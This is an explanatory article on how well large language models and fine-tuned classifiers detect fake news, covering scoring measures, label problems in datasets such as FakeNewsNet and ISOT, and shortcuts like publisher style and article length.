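# Large language models as fake-news detectors: reliability, differences between kinds of news, and what benchmark scores leave out

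## What it means to ask a language model whether news is fake

Fake-news detection, also called veracity detection, is the task of deciding whether a news item is true or false. For years, researchers built classifiers for this task, which were programs trained on large sets of labelled examples. Since 2023 researchers have also tried large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text and respond to written instructions. Without building anything, a user can paste an article into an LLM, ask whether it is real, and get an answer in seconds.

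Many people outside research now do something similar. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year before. Across 45 markets, a third of these users said they ask chatbots to assess how reliable a news source is. On the social network X, users can bring a chatbot into a public conversation to check a post. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

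### Claims, articles and outlets

The Reuters Institute's respondents ask about a source, while the people on X ask about a post, which often makes only one main claim. Much of the research discussed here instead scores verdicts on whole articles.

A claim is a single statement, such as "this footage comes from Iran". In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about the claims it was working on, using the neutral words a reader might use. It found multiple errors and warned against relying on the models, especially for breaking news. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported better results from a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The two findings may be compatible,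 because a published rebuttal often exists for propaganda that has circulated for a while but not for an hour-old video.

An article can make many claims. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, uses the full article as the unit of analysis, partly because splitting it into claims would add another source of variation. That is reasonable, but a label of either real or fake can't show that an article contains nine true statements and one false one.

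Judging an outlet means rating a publisher's whole output. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from judging single articles, with article verdicts serving at most as inputs to a verdict on the website. There is also no definitive set of correct ratings for outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which studies how models that handle both images and text rate news brands, compares their ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a third-party rating service. The paper describes that service as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and does not treat its scores as ground truth.

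### What "fake" means

Studies define "fake news" differently. In the narrow sense, it is a story that someone made up and presented as journalism. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, by Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, uses this definition, which comes from earlier work.

In a broader sense, "fake news" covers anything inaccurate, including honest mistakes. Accuracy comes in degrees, so someone has to decide where to draw the line. Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, reduced ten datasets to the two labels "real" and "fake". For statements that fact-checkers had graded on a six-step scale, they counted "half-true" as real and the three grades below it as fake. In one of the ten datasets, the "real" items are satire, which is not accurate but is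 not meant to deceive. Professional fact-checkers also draw the line in different places. On a sample of 100 posts, *@Grok Is This True?* reports 64.0% agreement between human fact-checkers and 54.5% agreement between those fact-checkers and the Grok bot.

Under a third definition, a story is fake if it comes from an unreliable publisher. Labeling this way takes little work because one decision about a website covers every story on it, but it mislabels accurate stories from disreputable outlets. Lai's example is the celebrity site TMZ, which reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. A detector trained to treat gossip sites as unreliable would have called that report fake, even though it was real by the other two definitions.

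### One verdict, step by step

Lai's study prints its whole prompt, which shows what a text-only verdict involves. One genuine article in its data is headlined "Oscars Debut New Rules To Avoid Another Envelope Mix-Up". The researcher's program pastes the article's text beneath a short instruction to read it and "determine whether it is real or fake". The model has to answer with one of those two labels, score the article's credibility on a scale from 0 to 1, and add a rationale of a single sentence. An invented but typical reply would be "real", 0.9, and a remark that the story describes a plausible procedural change at a known institution. The program stores the label and repeats the process with the next article.

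In this setup, which researchers call zero-shot prompting, the model gets instructions but no labelled examples. In Lai's version it also gets no search results, no separate information about the publisher and no request to reason at length. Lai set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, to zero.

The prompt does not define "fake", so the definition has to come from the model's training. The model generates the credibility score as text, just as it generates the label, so the score is not necessarily a probability. Treating 0.7 as a 70% chance that an article is real requires first checking that about 70% of the articles with that score are real. The model also generates its reply from left to right, with the verdict before the rationale, so the rationale cannot have led to the verdict unless the model reasoned out of sight beforehand.

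There is also no option to answer "cannot tell". A person given a 230-word article about an actor's divorce (roughly the average length in one of Lai's samples) would probably want that option if they knew nothing about the couple and couldn't look anything up.

### What the model has to go on

A model given only the text can base its verdict on the article's wording, the plausibility of the events, and whatever it retains from its training data. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, looked for all three in the explanations of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They sampled 500 items from GossipCop, the entertainment part of the widely used FakeNewsNet dataset, and sorted the model's explanations by hand. Wording came up in 71% of them, common sense in 60% and factual knowledge in 24%, and some explanations used more than one.

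Their examples, from a second dataset of Chinese social media posts, show how differently these routes work. One post warned that nearly all of that year's cherries had maggots. GPT-3.5 correctly called it fake, on the ground that the tone was urgent and seemed meant to spread panic. An urgent tone is a reason to be wary, but a true warning about food might well sound urgent too. Another post accused a local official of owning nine properties and having six wives. The model correctly called this fake too, explaining that such a thing hardly ever happens. A third post falsely reported that a party congress had lowered the marriage age to 18, and the model labelled it "real", citing Chinese law in support. Verdicts that appealed to facts were the least accurate of the three kinds, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the model's tendency to make facts up.

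GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models have far more knowledge. The percentages also describe the reasons the model gave, which may not be what produced the label. But any model that sees only the text has only the same kinds of evidence, and memory is the most uneven of them. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) found that LLMs judge claims in national and international news better than claims in local news, and suggest this is because the training data covers the bigger stories more fully.

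Memory can also make a model look better at spotting false news than it is. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), three models rated credible news more than two points above falsehoods that fact-checkers had already exposed. When two of the models were also tested on newly generated falsehoods, which could not have been in their training data, the gap shrank to 0.38 and 0.61 points. The study attributes part of the difference to recognition rather than reasoning.

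### Scoring the verdicts

To score a detector, researchers run it on articles that already have labels and count four outcomes. By convention "fake" is the positive class, in the sense that a smoke alarm going off is a positive. A false positive is therefore a real article that the detector calls fake. The table of the four counts is known as a confusion matrix. Here is one for an invented set of 100 articles, 30 of them fake:

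| | Detector's label: fake | Detector's label: real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake article | 18 true positives (TP) | 12 false negatives (FN) | 30 |
| Real article | 7 false positives (FP) | 63 true negatives (TN) | 70 |

The usual measures all come from these four numbers.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all articles | 81/100 = 0.81 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 18/25 = 0.72 |
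| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 7/70 = 0.10 |
| F1, fake class | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.65 |
| F1, real class | the same, with "real" as the positive class | 0.87 |
| Macro-F1 | average of the two F1 scores | 0.76 |

Accuracy is the easiest measure to understand but also the easiest to misread. A detector that called every article real would score 0.70 on this set while catching no fakes. On the GossipCop test set that Hu and colleagues used, which has 1,024 real articles and 234 fake ones, the same detector would score 0.81.

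F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, guards against this because it stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 gets an F1 of only 0.18. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of both classes, giving them equal weight even when one is rare. The detector that calls everything real drops to a macro-F1 of about 0.45 on the GossipCop test set, counting its F1 on the fake class as zero. Many papers report both accuracy and macro-F1, including *ZoFia* (2025), which combines web search with several LLMs.

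Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. In the example, the detector flags 10% of the real articles (its false-positive rate), but 28% of its flags (7 of 25) are wrong, so its precision is 72%. The false-positive rate measures how often honest publishers' articles are wrongly flagged. Readers can use precision to judge how far to trust a warning, but it changes with prevalence, the share of articles that are fake.

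None of these measures shows which real articles the model flags as fake. Suppose 50 of the 70 real articles are entertainment news and 20 are hard news, meaning reports on public affairs, crime and institutions. If six of the seven false positives are entertainment stories, the false-positive rate is 12% for entertainment and 5% for hard news, but every number in the table stays the same. Lai's main measure is the difference between these two rates, here 7 percentage points.

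Scores also depend on how many labels there are. Random guessing gets about 0.5 with two equally common labels and about 0.17 with six. In *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, models relying on built-in knowledge alone reached a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. That test asked for finer distinctions than true or false, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.76.

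### From word counts to prompts

Early detectors typically counted the words in each article, gave more weight to those that were rare elsewhere, and learned which ones went with the label "fake". Neural networks followed, and then fine-tuned classifiers. These are models, often fairly small ones such as BERT or DeBERTa, that have already learned from general text and are trained further on items labelled real or fake. Prompted LLMs arrived with ChatGPT. Huang, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FakeGPT*, tested the chatbot on writing, explaining and detecting fake news, and judged its detection commendable with room for improvement. *Large Language Model Agent for Fake News Detection* (2024) introduced FactAgent, in which an LLM follows a workflow modelled on how human experts check a story, instead of answering a single prompt, and uses no labelled training data.

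Few-shot prompting falls between zero-shot prompting and fine-tuning. It puts a handful of labelled examples into the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Hu and colleagues compared all three on GossipCop. GPT-3.5 had a macro-F1 of 0.57 with zero-shot prompting, not far above the 0.45 for calling everything real. Its score rose to 0.70 with two real and two fake examples in the prompt. BERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned on GossipCop's training articles, reached 0.77.

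More recent comparisons still tend to favour fine-tuning. Maggini and colleagues found that it outperformed prompting across ten datasets in five languages, but the LLMs they prompted were small (Llama-3.1-8B was one), so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Dell’Oglio and colleagues found that fine-tuned models did well on the dataset they had trained on but struggled on others, a weakness that a test on a single dataset would miss.

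## How FakeNewsNet and similar datasets decide what is real and fake

A detector's score is hard to interpret if the dataset's labels are wrong or reflect something other than whether an article is true. This is a concern for FakeNewsNet, which includes GossipCop, because fact-checkers don't seem to have examined most of its articles.

Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) built FakeNewsNet from two fact-checking websites: PolitiFact, which covers American politics, and GossipCop, which covered celebrity news. They gathered articles, the tweets that shared them and the profiles of the people who tweeted. Text-only tests of LLMs use just the articles and their labels.

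### PolitiFact: from a claim to an article

PolitiFact's journalists rate claims on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true". Each rating applies to the claim, not to the whole page where it appeared.

Shu and colleagues reduced these rulings to two labels using two lists on PolitiFact's site, one of fact-checks filed under "fake news" and one of statements ruled "true". Each fact-check links to the page where the claim appeared, and they used that page as the article. If the page was gone, a program looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, or took the closest match from a Google search.

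Using these lists avoids awkward decisions about "half-true" statements, but it probably fills the two classes with different kinds of pages. One of the paper's fake examples is a story about Donald Trump's approval rating beating Obama's and Reagan's. The real item beside it is titled "President Trump in Moon Township Pennsylvania", which sounds more like a recording of a rally than a news report. A classifier could separate many such pairs without judging whether anything in them is true. A whole speech might also be labeled "real" because PolitiFact confirmed one sentence of it.

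The claims are also not a random sample of political talk, since fact-checkers tend to pick doubtful ones. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) describes a set of PolitiFact rulings from January 2021 to October 2024, with 200 claims for each grade except "true", for which there were only 165.

### GossipCop: from a rumour to an article

GossipCop rated celebrity stories from 0 (pure fiction) to 10 (entirely true), according to *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021), which calls the site Suggest. Shu and colleagues labelled every story that scored under 5 as fake, so a rumour that scored 4 and may be partly true gets the same label as a complete invention.

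GossipCop's pages did not give the addresses of the stories they debunked, so the researchers had to find them. They started from GossipCop's headline, which usually denied the rumour, as in "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring, Despite Report". Their program removed the negative words to approximate the original claim ("Jennifer Aniston Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring") and searched for it on Google or in the Wayback Machine. When the headline quoted the original story, the program searched for the quoted words together with the celebrities' names. The researchers then labelled the article it selected with GossipCop's verdict. But the search could also return a report of the couple's denial, or an unrelated story about the same people, and either would enter the dataset as fake.

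GossipCop supplied few real entertainment stories, because almost 90% of its stories scored below 5. Shu and colleagues write that they instead collected articles from E! Online, an entertainment site they describe as well known and trusted, and counted them all as real. By this account, someone investigated the rumours labelled fake, but the real label depends on the publisher's reputation.

### Who published the real articles?

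*A Heuristic-driven Uncertainty based Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection* (Das, Basak and Dutta, 2021) repeats the E! Online explanation, but its data don't fit that explanation very well. Das, Basak and Dutta counted publishers because their detector used an article's publisher to help classify it, and they found 2,244 distinct sources across the two parts of FakeNewsNet.

Shu and colleagues attribute the GossipCop fakes to 209 publishers and the PolitiFact fakes to 301. Even if all 624 real PolitiFact items came from different sites, adding E! Online would bring the total to only 1,135. Most of the rest of the 2,244 sources counted must therefore belong to the real GossipCop class, unless the count includes many duplicates, such as the same site with and without "www".

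The most common sources also suggest that GossipCop's real articles come from more than one site. In the training data that Das and colleagues used, *People* has 1,769 articles, the *Daily Mail* 943 and *Us Weekly* 697, and more than 80% of each site's articles are labeled "real". Those percentages may be wrong, since other entries in the same tables look like misprints. Still, Lai also found hard news, opinion pieces and promotional material among GossipCop's real articles, a wider range than one would expect from a single celebrity-news site.

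Shu and colleagues do not explain the basis for labelling articles from these other sites as real. This is a problem for anyone studying false positives, because flagging an article as fake is a false positive only if the article is genuine.

GossipCop's fake stories are concentrated among fewer publishers. Of the 209 publishers with fake stories in the dataset, 114 have just one, and the other 95 have an average of about 62 each. That is enough for a classifier to learn the writing style of some of those sites.

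### Many versions of one dataset

Papers usually give FakeNewsNet's size as 432 fake and 624 real items for PolitiFact, and 5,323 fake and 16,817 real items for GossipCop. Because of copyright and Twitter's rules, its code repository contains only web addresses, titles and tweet IDs. Researchers have to download the articles themselves and can get only those still online, so few can work with the full dataset.

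Two early attempts show how much this changed the data. Balestrucci and De Nicola (2020), in *Credulous Users and Fake News*, counted the items whose tweets they could still find, and Das and colleagues counted the items they could collect with their own crawl.

| Version | PolitiFact fake | PolitiFact real | GossipCop fake | GossipCop real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, all items | 432 | 624 | 5,323 | 16,817 |
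| Shu and colleagues, items with text | 420 | 528 | 4,947 | 16,694 |
| Balestrucci and De Nicola | 392 | 407 | 5,135 | 15,759 |
| Das and colleagues | 401 | 610 | 5,323 | 15,151 |

The losses differ between real and fake items. Balestrucci and De Nicola lost about a third of the real political items (originally 622 by their count, not 624) but only 9% of the fake ones. Das and colleagues blamed Twitter's removal of fake news for their missing items, yet they lost 1,666 real GossipCop items and no fake ones.

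By 2026 the dataset had shrunk further. *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026) used 18,018 articles with text (13,574 real and 4,444 fake), about a fifth fewer than Shu and colleagues had. Some versions are smaller by design. One, made for the software library DGL, represents each story as a network of Twitter users and has 314 items from PolitiFact and 5,464 from GossipCop.

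Dead links can't explain why Shu and colleagues give the number of GossipCop fakes as 6,048 instead of 5,323 where they discuss publishers. They kept the higher figure in the 2020 journal version. Two results "on GossipCop" may therefore come from different sets of articles, with different proportions of fakes.

### What a simple model can find

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, looked for labels that the articles could not support. One of their examples from GossipCop, "NYC terror attack: Celebrities react on social media", collects messages of sympathy after a truck attack that killed eight people in New York and backs up each reaction with the celebrity's tweet. The dataset labels it unreliable. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the automated search paired GossipCop's verdict with the wrong article. They found a few such mismatches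 and doubted that Shu and colleagues' search rules could prevent them all.

A very crude classifier that used only the titles and added up a weight for each word reached about 78% accuracy on FakeNewsNet. A BERT model given both title and article reached 81%. The words that counted most towards "fake" in the crude classifier included "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "trump", while those that counted most towards "real" included "season", "awards", "at" and "the".

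Many of the rumours GossipCop checked were about a small group of very famous people, so their names are associated with the label "fake". A classifier that learns this association is more likely to label a true story about Brad Pitt as fake. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a small gap between the performance of a crude model and a strong one is a useful warning sign that the strong model may not be doing much more than the crude one.

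About 75% of FakeNewsNet's items are real, so on a test set with that mix, the crude model's 78% accuracy would be barely better than labeling everything real. Both models would then have learned little, and their similar scores would be weaker evidence of shortcuts. The words with the largest weights are better evidence of the problem than the two accuracy figures.

### Learning the publisher instead of the truth

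Zhou and colleagues ran a cleaner test on NELA-GT, a large collection of articles taken directly from news sites. Each article is labeled reliable or unreliable according to Media Bias/Fact Check's rating of the whole site. They trained their word-weight model and RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, in three ways. The figures are accuracies in percent, and guessing would score 50.

| Model and input | Random split | New publishers in the test | Shuffled publisher labels |
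|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights, title only | 77.5 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| RoBERTa, title only | 85.2 | 70.4 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9 | 80.4 | 95.0 |

In a random split, articles from the same site appear in both the training data and the test data. RoBERTa scores almost perfectly on this split when given full articles, but its accuracy falls by more than 16 points when none of the test sites appear in the training data.

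For the last column, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the labels among the publishers, so that "reliable" no longer meant reliable. A model could then do well only by recognising the site and remembering its arbitrary label, and RoBERTa still got 95%. A score of 97% with the true labels is therefore no evidence that the model can judge news.

The 80.4% score on new publishers suggests that some of what the model learned applies beyond the publishers it trained on. But that score is an average of five splits, with results ranging from below 60% to above 90%. The model did better on sites that resembled those in its training data, so it may be less reliable on a newly created fake-news site unlike them.

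As with TMZ, a publisher's label can be wrong for a single story. The *Daily Mail* accurately reported that Roy Moore was suing Sacha Baron Cohen, but NELA-GT counts the report as unreliable. In FakeNewsNet, the *Daily Mail* is one of the largest sources of articles, and most of them seem to be labeled "real". A detector that learned how one dataset labels the paper would score lower on the other.

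### The ISOT corpus and its 99% scores

The popular ISOT corpus has 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Many classifiers score above 98% on it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) investigates why.

Each article in the corpus has a subject field. All the real articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and the fake ones have six other subjects, such as "left-news" and "Government News". Verma trained a classifier on this field alone, and it reached an F1 of 1.000.

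Most researchers would leave that field out, but the articles contain giveaways too. The agency's name appears in 99.21% of the real articles, usually in the opening line, and in 0.04% of the fake ones. The dataset also contains thousands of duplicates, so in an ordinary random split, 19.37% of the test articles appear word for word in the training data.

Using only titles and articles, Verma's simple word-based classifier had an F1 of 0.9935. Removing both the agency's name and the duplicates lowered it to just 0.9814. One might take this as good news, since the classifier hardly needed the obvious leaks. Verma's next tests suggest otherwise:

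- With only 543 training articles, the classifier still reached an F1 of 0.933.
- After Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, it reached 0.926.
- The strongest signs of a real article were habits of a news agency, such as "said" and the names of weekdays. The strongest signs of a fake one were habits of web publishing, such as "video", "featured image" and "Getty".

There is thus no short list of suspicious words to delete. The two classes differ in house style from beginning to end.

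### Publisher signature and content

Verma describes the problem with a little notation. Treat each document as a pair, *d* = (*s*, *c*). Here *s* is the publisher's signature, meaning its style, formatting and editing habits, and *c* is the content that bears on whether the story is true. The label is *y*. The mutual information *I*(*s*; *y*) measures how much knowing the signature reduces one's uncertainty about the label. Verma's claim is that

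*I*(*s*; *y*) in the benchmark ≫ *I*(*s*; *y*) in actual use.

In ISOT, a classifier can label almost every article correctly by checking for the Reuters signature, whereas guessing would be right about half the time because the two classes are nearly equal in size. Outside the dataset, the source is a less dependable guide, since reliable agencies sometimes get stories wrong and disreputable sites often get them right.

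ISOT has no Reuters article labelled fake and no article from a flagged site labelled real. A detector that has learned to trust anything that reads like Reuters could therefore get a perfect score, as could one that checks the facts, even though the two would disagree about a false Reuters report or an accurate story from a flagged site. Nothing in the data favours the detector that checks facts, and house style is much easier to learn. More articles of the same kind wouldn't help, but, as Verma points out, true and false stories from the same publisher would.

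A stronger model doesn't solve this either. Verma trained classifiers on some of ISOT's subjects and tested them on others. DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, had an F1 of 0.9995 on held-out articles from the subjects it had trained on, but only 0.26 on the new subjects, where a simple word-based model scored 0.81. Both models' scores fell partly because only 12% of the new test articles were fake, compared with 46% in the usual split. When Verma evened out the proportions, DistilBERT still did much worse, scoring 0.69 against the word-based model's 0.94.

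Testing on later articles, by contrast, barely lowered the scores. A publisher's style changes slowly, so splitting the data by date can seem like a demanding test even though models can still use the shortcut.

### Moving to another dataset

Verma's last test used LIAR, a dataset of about 12,800 short statements rated by PolitiFact. Verma counted the three lowest of the six ratings as fake and ran the three ISOT-trained models on LIAR's 1,267 test statements. Verma measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake item a higher fake score than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and none was as accurate as calling every statement real.

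This is a large drop, but LIAR is a hard test because its statements average 18 words, while ISOT's articles average more than 400. A model that had learned something useful about articles might still be unable to apply it to a single sentence about, say, a state budget. Verma acknowledges that the test changes both the source and the type of text.

Kishi and colleagues tested how well models trained on one collection of full articles work on another. Their BERT model, trained on ISOT, scored a macro-F1 of 0.999 on ISOT but only 0.224 on FakeNewsNet. Labelling every FakeNewsNet article fake would score about 0.20, so the model may have done nearly that. ISOT consists mostly of political news, whereas FakeNewsNet leans heavily towards entertainment, and celebrity news is rarely written in the style of a Reuters report. The failure on LIAR was evidently not due only to its short texts.

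The same study found some evidence in favour of publisher-level labels. Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on the 2019 edition of NELA-GT, which covers 261 sources, and gave each article its publisher's label. This model scored 0.600 on FakeNewsNet and 0.961 on ISOT. On a third dataset, from the data-science site Kaggle, it scored 0.671, higher than the 0.631 scored by a model trained on that dataset's own articles. Adding the NELA-GT articles to the other training sets raised scores by 27 points on average on datasets the models had not been trained on, and lowered scores by 0.7 points on those they had.

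A likely reason is that with hundreds of publishers, no single house style gives away the answer, and this variety may matter more than some wrong labels. But the 0.961 on ISOT is less impressive than it looks, because ISOT's labels follow the publisher in practice, although Kishi and colleagues class them as article-level. A model that is good at telling news agencies from disreputable websites should therefore do well there. The NELA-GT model's score also fell from 0.787 on its own edition to 0.613 on the next year's, which had about twice as many sources.

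### When length gives the answer away

A shortcut can also be a feature other than wording, such as article length. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) examined Ax-to-Grind, a dataset of Urdu news labeled by expert journalists. Its fake articles average 117 words and its real ones 35. Haroon attributes the difference to how the dataset was assembled, with real items that are mostly brief dispatches and fabricated ones that tend to be longer pieces.

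Haroon trained a multilingual language model on this collection and tested it on a second Urdu dataset, Notri-Fact, where real and fake articles both average 160 to 170 words, which is long by the standards of the first collection. The model classified 99.7% of them as fake, although only half were. When trained on Notri-Fact and tested on the first collection, where real and fake articles differ in length, it reached an F1 of 0.771.

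Haroon reports a macro-F1 of 0.005 for the failed transfer. That can't be right, since a detector that labels everything fake scores about 0.33 on a balanced set. The figure is consistent with the F1 for the real class alone. The verdict counts are enough to show the collapse.

Fake and real articles differ much less in length in two English datasets than in the Urdu one. In ISOT, fake articles average 429 words and real ones 395. In WELFake, a larger collection that combines four sources, the averages are 893 and 679. Length is therefore probably a minor clue in these two datasets. Researchers should still report average lengths, since checking them takes only a few lines of code.

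### Which flaws matter for a zero-shot model?

A trained classifier can use any pattern that correlates with the labels, even one that has nothing to do with whether the news is true. A zero-shot model hasn't seen the labels, so it can't learn from ISOT that "worldnews" means real, or from Ax-to-Grind that long texts are fake. Duplicates across the training and test sets don't help it, because it doesn't use the training set.

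Comparisons between fine-tuned and zero-shot detectors are uneven because only the fine-tuned ones have been trained on the dataset's labels. Some of the fine-tuned BERT's lead over zero-shot GPT-3.5 on GossipCop may have come from patterns such as celebrity names, which would not help on another dataset. Even the four labelled examples in a few-shot prompt can give a model some information about how a dataset separates real news from fake.

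Some leaks do affect a zero-shot model, because it learned to associate those cues with real or fake news during training. An LLM's training data includes a great deal about Reuters, so if nearly every real article in a test opens with the agency's name, the model could answer correctly just by treating Reuters as reliable. Removing the name may not be enough if the model also recognises the style. Prior associations can also lower accuracy, for instance if a model treats all celebrity gossip as dubious.

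Wrong labels affect every detector's scores. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of GossipCop's "fake" articles were mislabeled like the one about the terror attack, although Zhou and colleagues did not find nearly that many. A perfect detector would then have a recall of 0.90, because its correct verdicts on those articles would count as misses. Likewise, if some of the unchecked "real" articles are false, a detector that catches them will get a worse false-positive rate.

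Label errors may lower the scores of zero-shot models more than those of trained classifiers. If the automated search tended to pick the wrong article from certain sites, a trained classifier could learn to reproduce the resulting errors and be marked correct, but a zero-shot model could not, unless the dataset was in its training data. That is possible, because the titles have been on GitHub for years in files whose names give the label, such as "gossipcop_fake.csv".

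## How accuracy varies with the model, the dataset and the kind of news

In March 2026, Dell'Oglio and colleagues at the University of Pisa published a comparison of twelve detection methods on ten English datasets. Three of the methods use word counts, three are neural networks trained from scratch, and two are the fine-tuned classifiers BERT and DeBERTa. Another, MERMAID, is designed to carry over from one dataset to another. The other three, Llama3-8B, Zephyr-7B-beta and Qwen3-32B, are LLMs given only a prompt. Qwen3-32B is the largest of these, with 32 billion parameters.

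All three LLMs are open models, which anyone can download and run. Qwen3-32B can reason at length before it answers, but the researchers switched this off so that it gave only a label. GossipCop is not among the ten datasets. When the researchers downloaded FakeNewsNet in November 2023, they could get texts only for the PolitiFact part, and for fewer than half of its items.

The table compares Qwen3-32B, prompted without examples, with DeBERTa, fine-tuned on each dataset's own training items.

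| Dataset | Material | Test items | Always choosing the commoner label | Qwen3-32B, zero-shot | DeBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | Celebrity gossip | 100 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| PolitiFact | Political articles | 101 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| LIAR-PLUS | Short political statements | 2,557 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| ISOT | Reuters against flagged sites | 8,854 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
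| FakeVsSatire | Fake political news against satire | 98 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Horne | Fake political news against real news and satire | 66 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Fakes | Reports on the war in Syria | 161 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Infodemic | Covid-19 posts | 2,119 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| NDF | Articles and posts on the Notre-Dame fire | 111 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cidii | Articles and posts on Islamic issues | 145 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

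The paper reports these scores as F1, but they appear to be accuracy. For example, one of the neural networks labelled every Syrian war report real. Its F1 was 0.69 on the real class and zero on the fake class, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.35, but its score in the main results is 0.53, the share of real articles in the dataset. The table therefore includes the score for always choosing the more common label, calculated from each dataset's totals. By that comparison, both models did poorly on short political statements, with scores of 0.60 and 0.63.

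Several of the test sets are also tiny. On celebrity gossip, the difference between 0.81 and 0.82 is a single article. Across five training runs with different random starting points, DeBERTa averaged 0.78 on that dataset, slightly below Qwen's score. The seven-point gap on PolitiFact amounts to about seven articles. With 100 test articles, chance alone can shift a score of 0.8 by seven or eight points in either direction. Dell’Oglio and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between DeBERTa and Qwen across the ten datasets, but a test with only ten data points would detect only large differences.

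### Where the fine-tuned model pulls ahead

DeBERTa leads zero-shot Qwen by an average of ten points, but most of that lead comes from three datasets: Horne (28 points), ISOT (25) and FakeVsSatire (20). On the other seven datasets, the lead averages just under four points, and about half of that comes from the Covid-19 posts.

Verma showed that the house style of Reuters reveals the correct label in ISOT, and only DeBERTa was trained on labels that let it learn this. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt closes part of the gap with DeBERTa. With three real and three fake articles, Llama3-8B went from 0.73 to 0.88 on ISOT, and Qwen from 0.75 to 0.81.

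The other two datasets with large gaps both contain satire.

### When satire counts as real

FakeVsSatire has 283 fake political stories and 203 satirical ones, but no ordinary reporting. Dell'Oglio and colleagues counted the satire as real so that they could use the dataset in a real-or-fake test. The articles labelled real therefore include one headlined "BREAKING: Bridge Collapse Claims Hillary Clinton, 14 Others".

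Qwen's prompt, however, defined real news as "factually accurate, verifiable, and presented objectively". A satirical story about a fatal bridge collapse that never happened meets none of these criteria, so a model that follows the definition will answer "fake", which counts as an error because the dataset labels satire as real. DeBERTa gets no definition and instead learns this labelling from 291 training articles.

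Qwen's score of 0.58 fits this explanation, because 58% of the articles are fake and a model that labelled everything fake would get the same score. Llama3-8B, which had the same prompt, scored 0.57. In another experiment, the researchers set aside 100 fake and 100 satirical articles for training, which raised the share of fakes among the remaining test articles to 64%. Both models' scores rose to 0.66. Since the scores were close to the share of fakes in both experiments, the models seem to have labelled nearly everything in this dataset fake, including the satire.

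A gap between genres can come from the labels. If someone pooled these datasets and calculated a false-positive rate for each kind of news, the rate would be close to 100% for satire and far lower for political reporting, so the model would seem strongly biased against satire. But "real" would mean "accurate" for political reporting and "not meant to deceive" for satire, and the prompt gave only the first meaning. Changing the labels or the prompt would close the gap, whereas a better model might widen it by recognising more of the satire as untrue. The labels also need checking before blaming a model for flagging entertainment news, because "real" may be based on the publisher's reputation there.

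Dell'Oglio and colleagues tested whether satire distorted their results by removing both satire datasets from the classifiers' training data. The overall ranking of methods stayed much the same, so satire in the training data did little harm. This test can't show whether the scoring was unfair to the LLMs, because their zero-shot answers don't depend on that training data.

### Political, war and health news

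On the two political datasets without satire, Qwen scored 0.79 for PolitiFact's articles but only 0.60 for the short statements in LIAR-PLUS, which PolitiFact's journalists also rated. An article gives a detector more information than a single sentence does. The labels in LIAR-PLUS are also harder to tell apart, because "half-true" counts as real and "barely true" as fake. Even DeBERTa, trained on more than 7,600 statements, scored only three points higher than Qwen on LIAR-PLUS.

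All the methods failed on the Syrian war reports, scoring between 0.42 and 0.56, where always answering "real" would score 0.53. The false reports name actual places such as Palmyra and Aleppo, cite official-sounding sources and keep a neutral tone. One that DeBERTa classified as real says that Daesh (the Islamic State group) executed at least 128 civilians in the town of Al-Qaryatayn. Nothing in a sentence like that shows whether it is true, so more training on similar sentences is unlikely to help. The detectors did far worse on these reports, which are conventional hard news, than on celebrity gossip.

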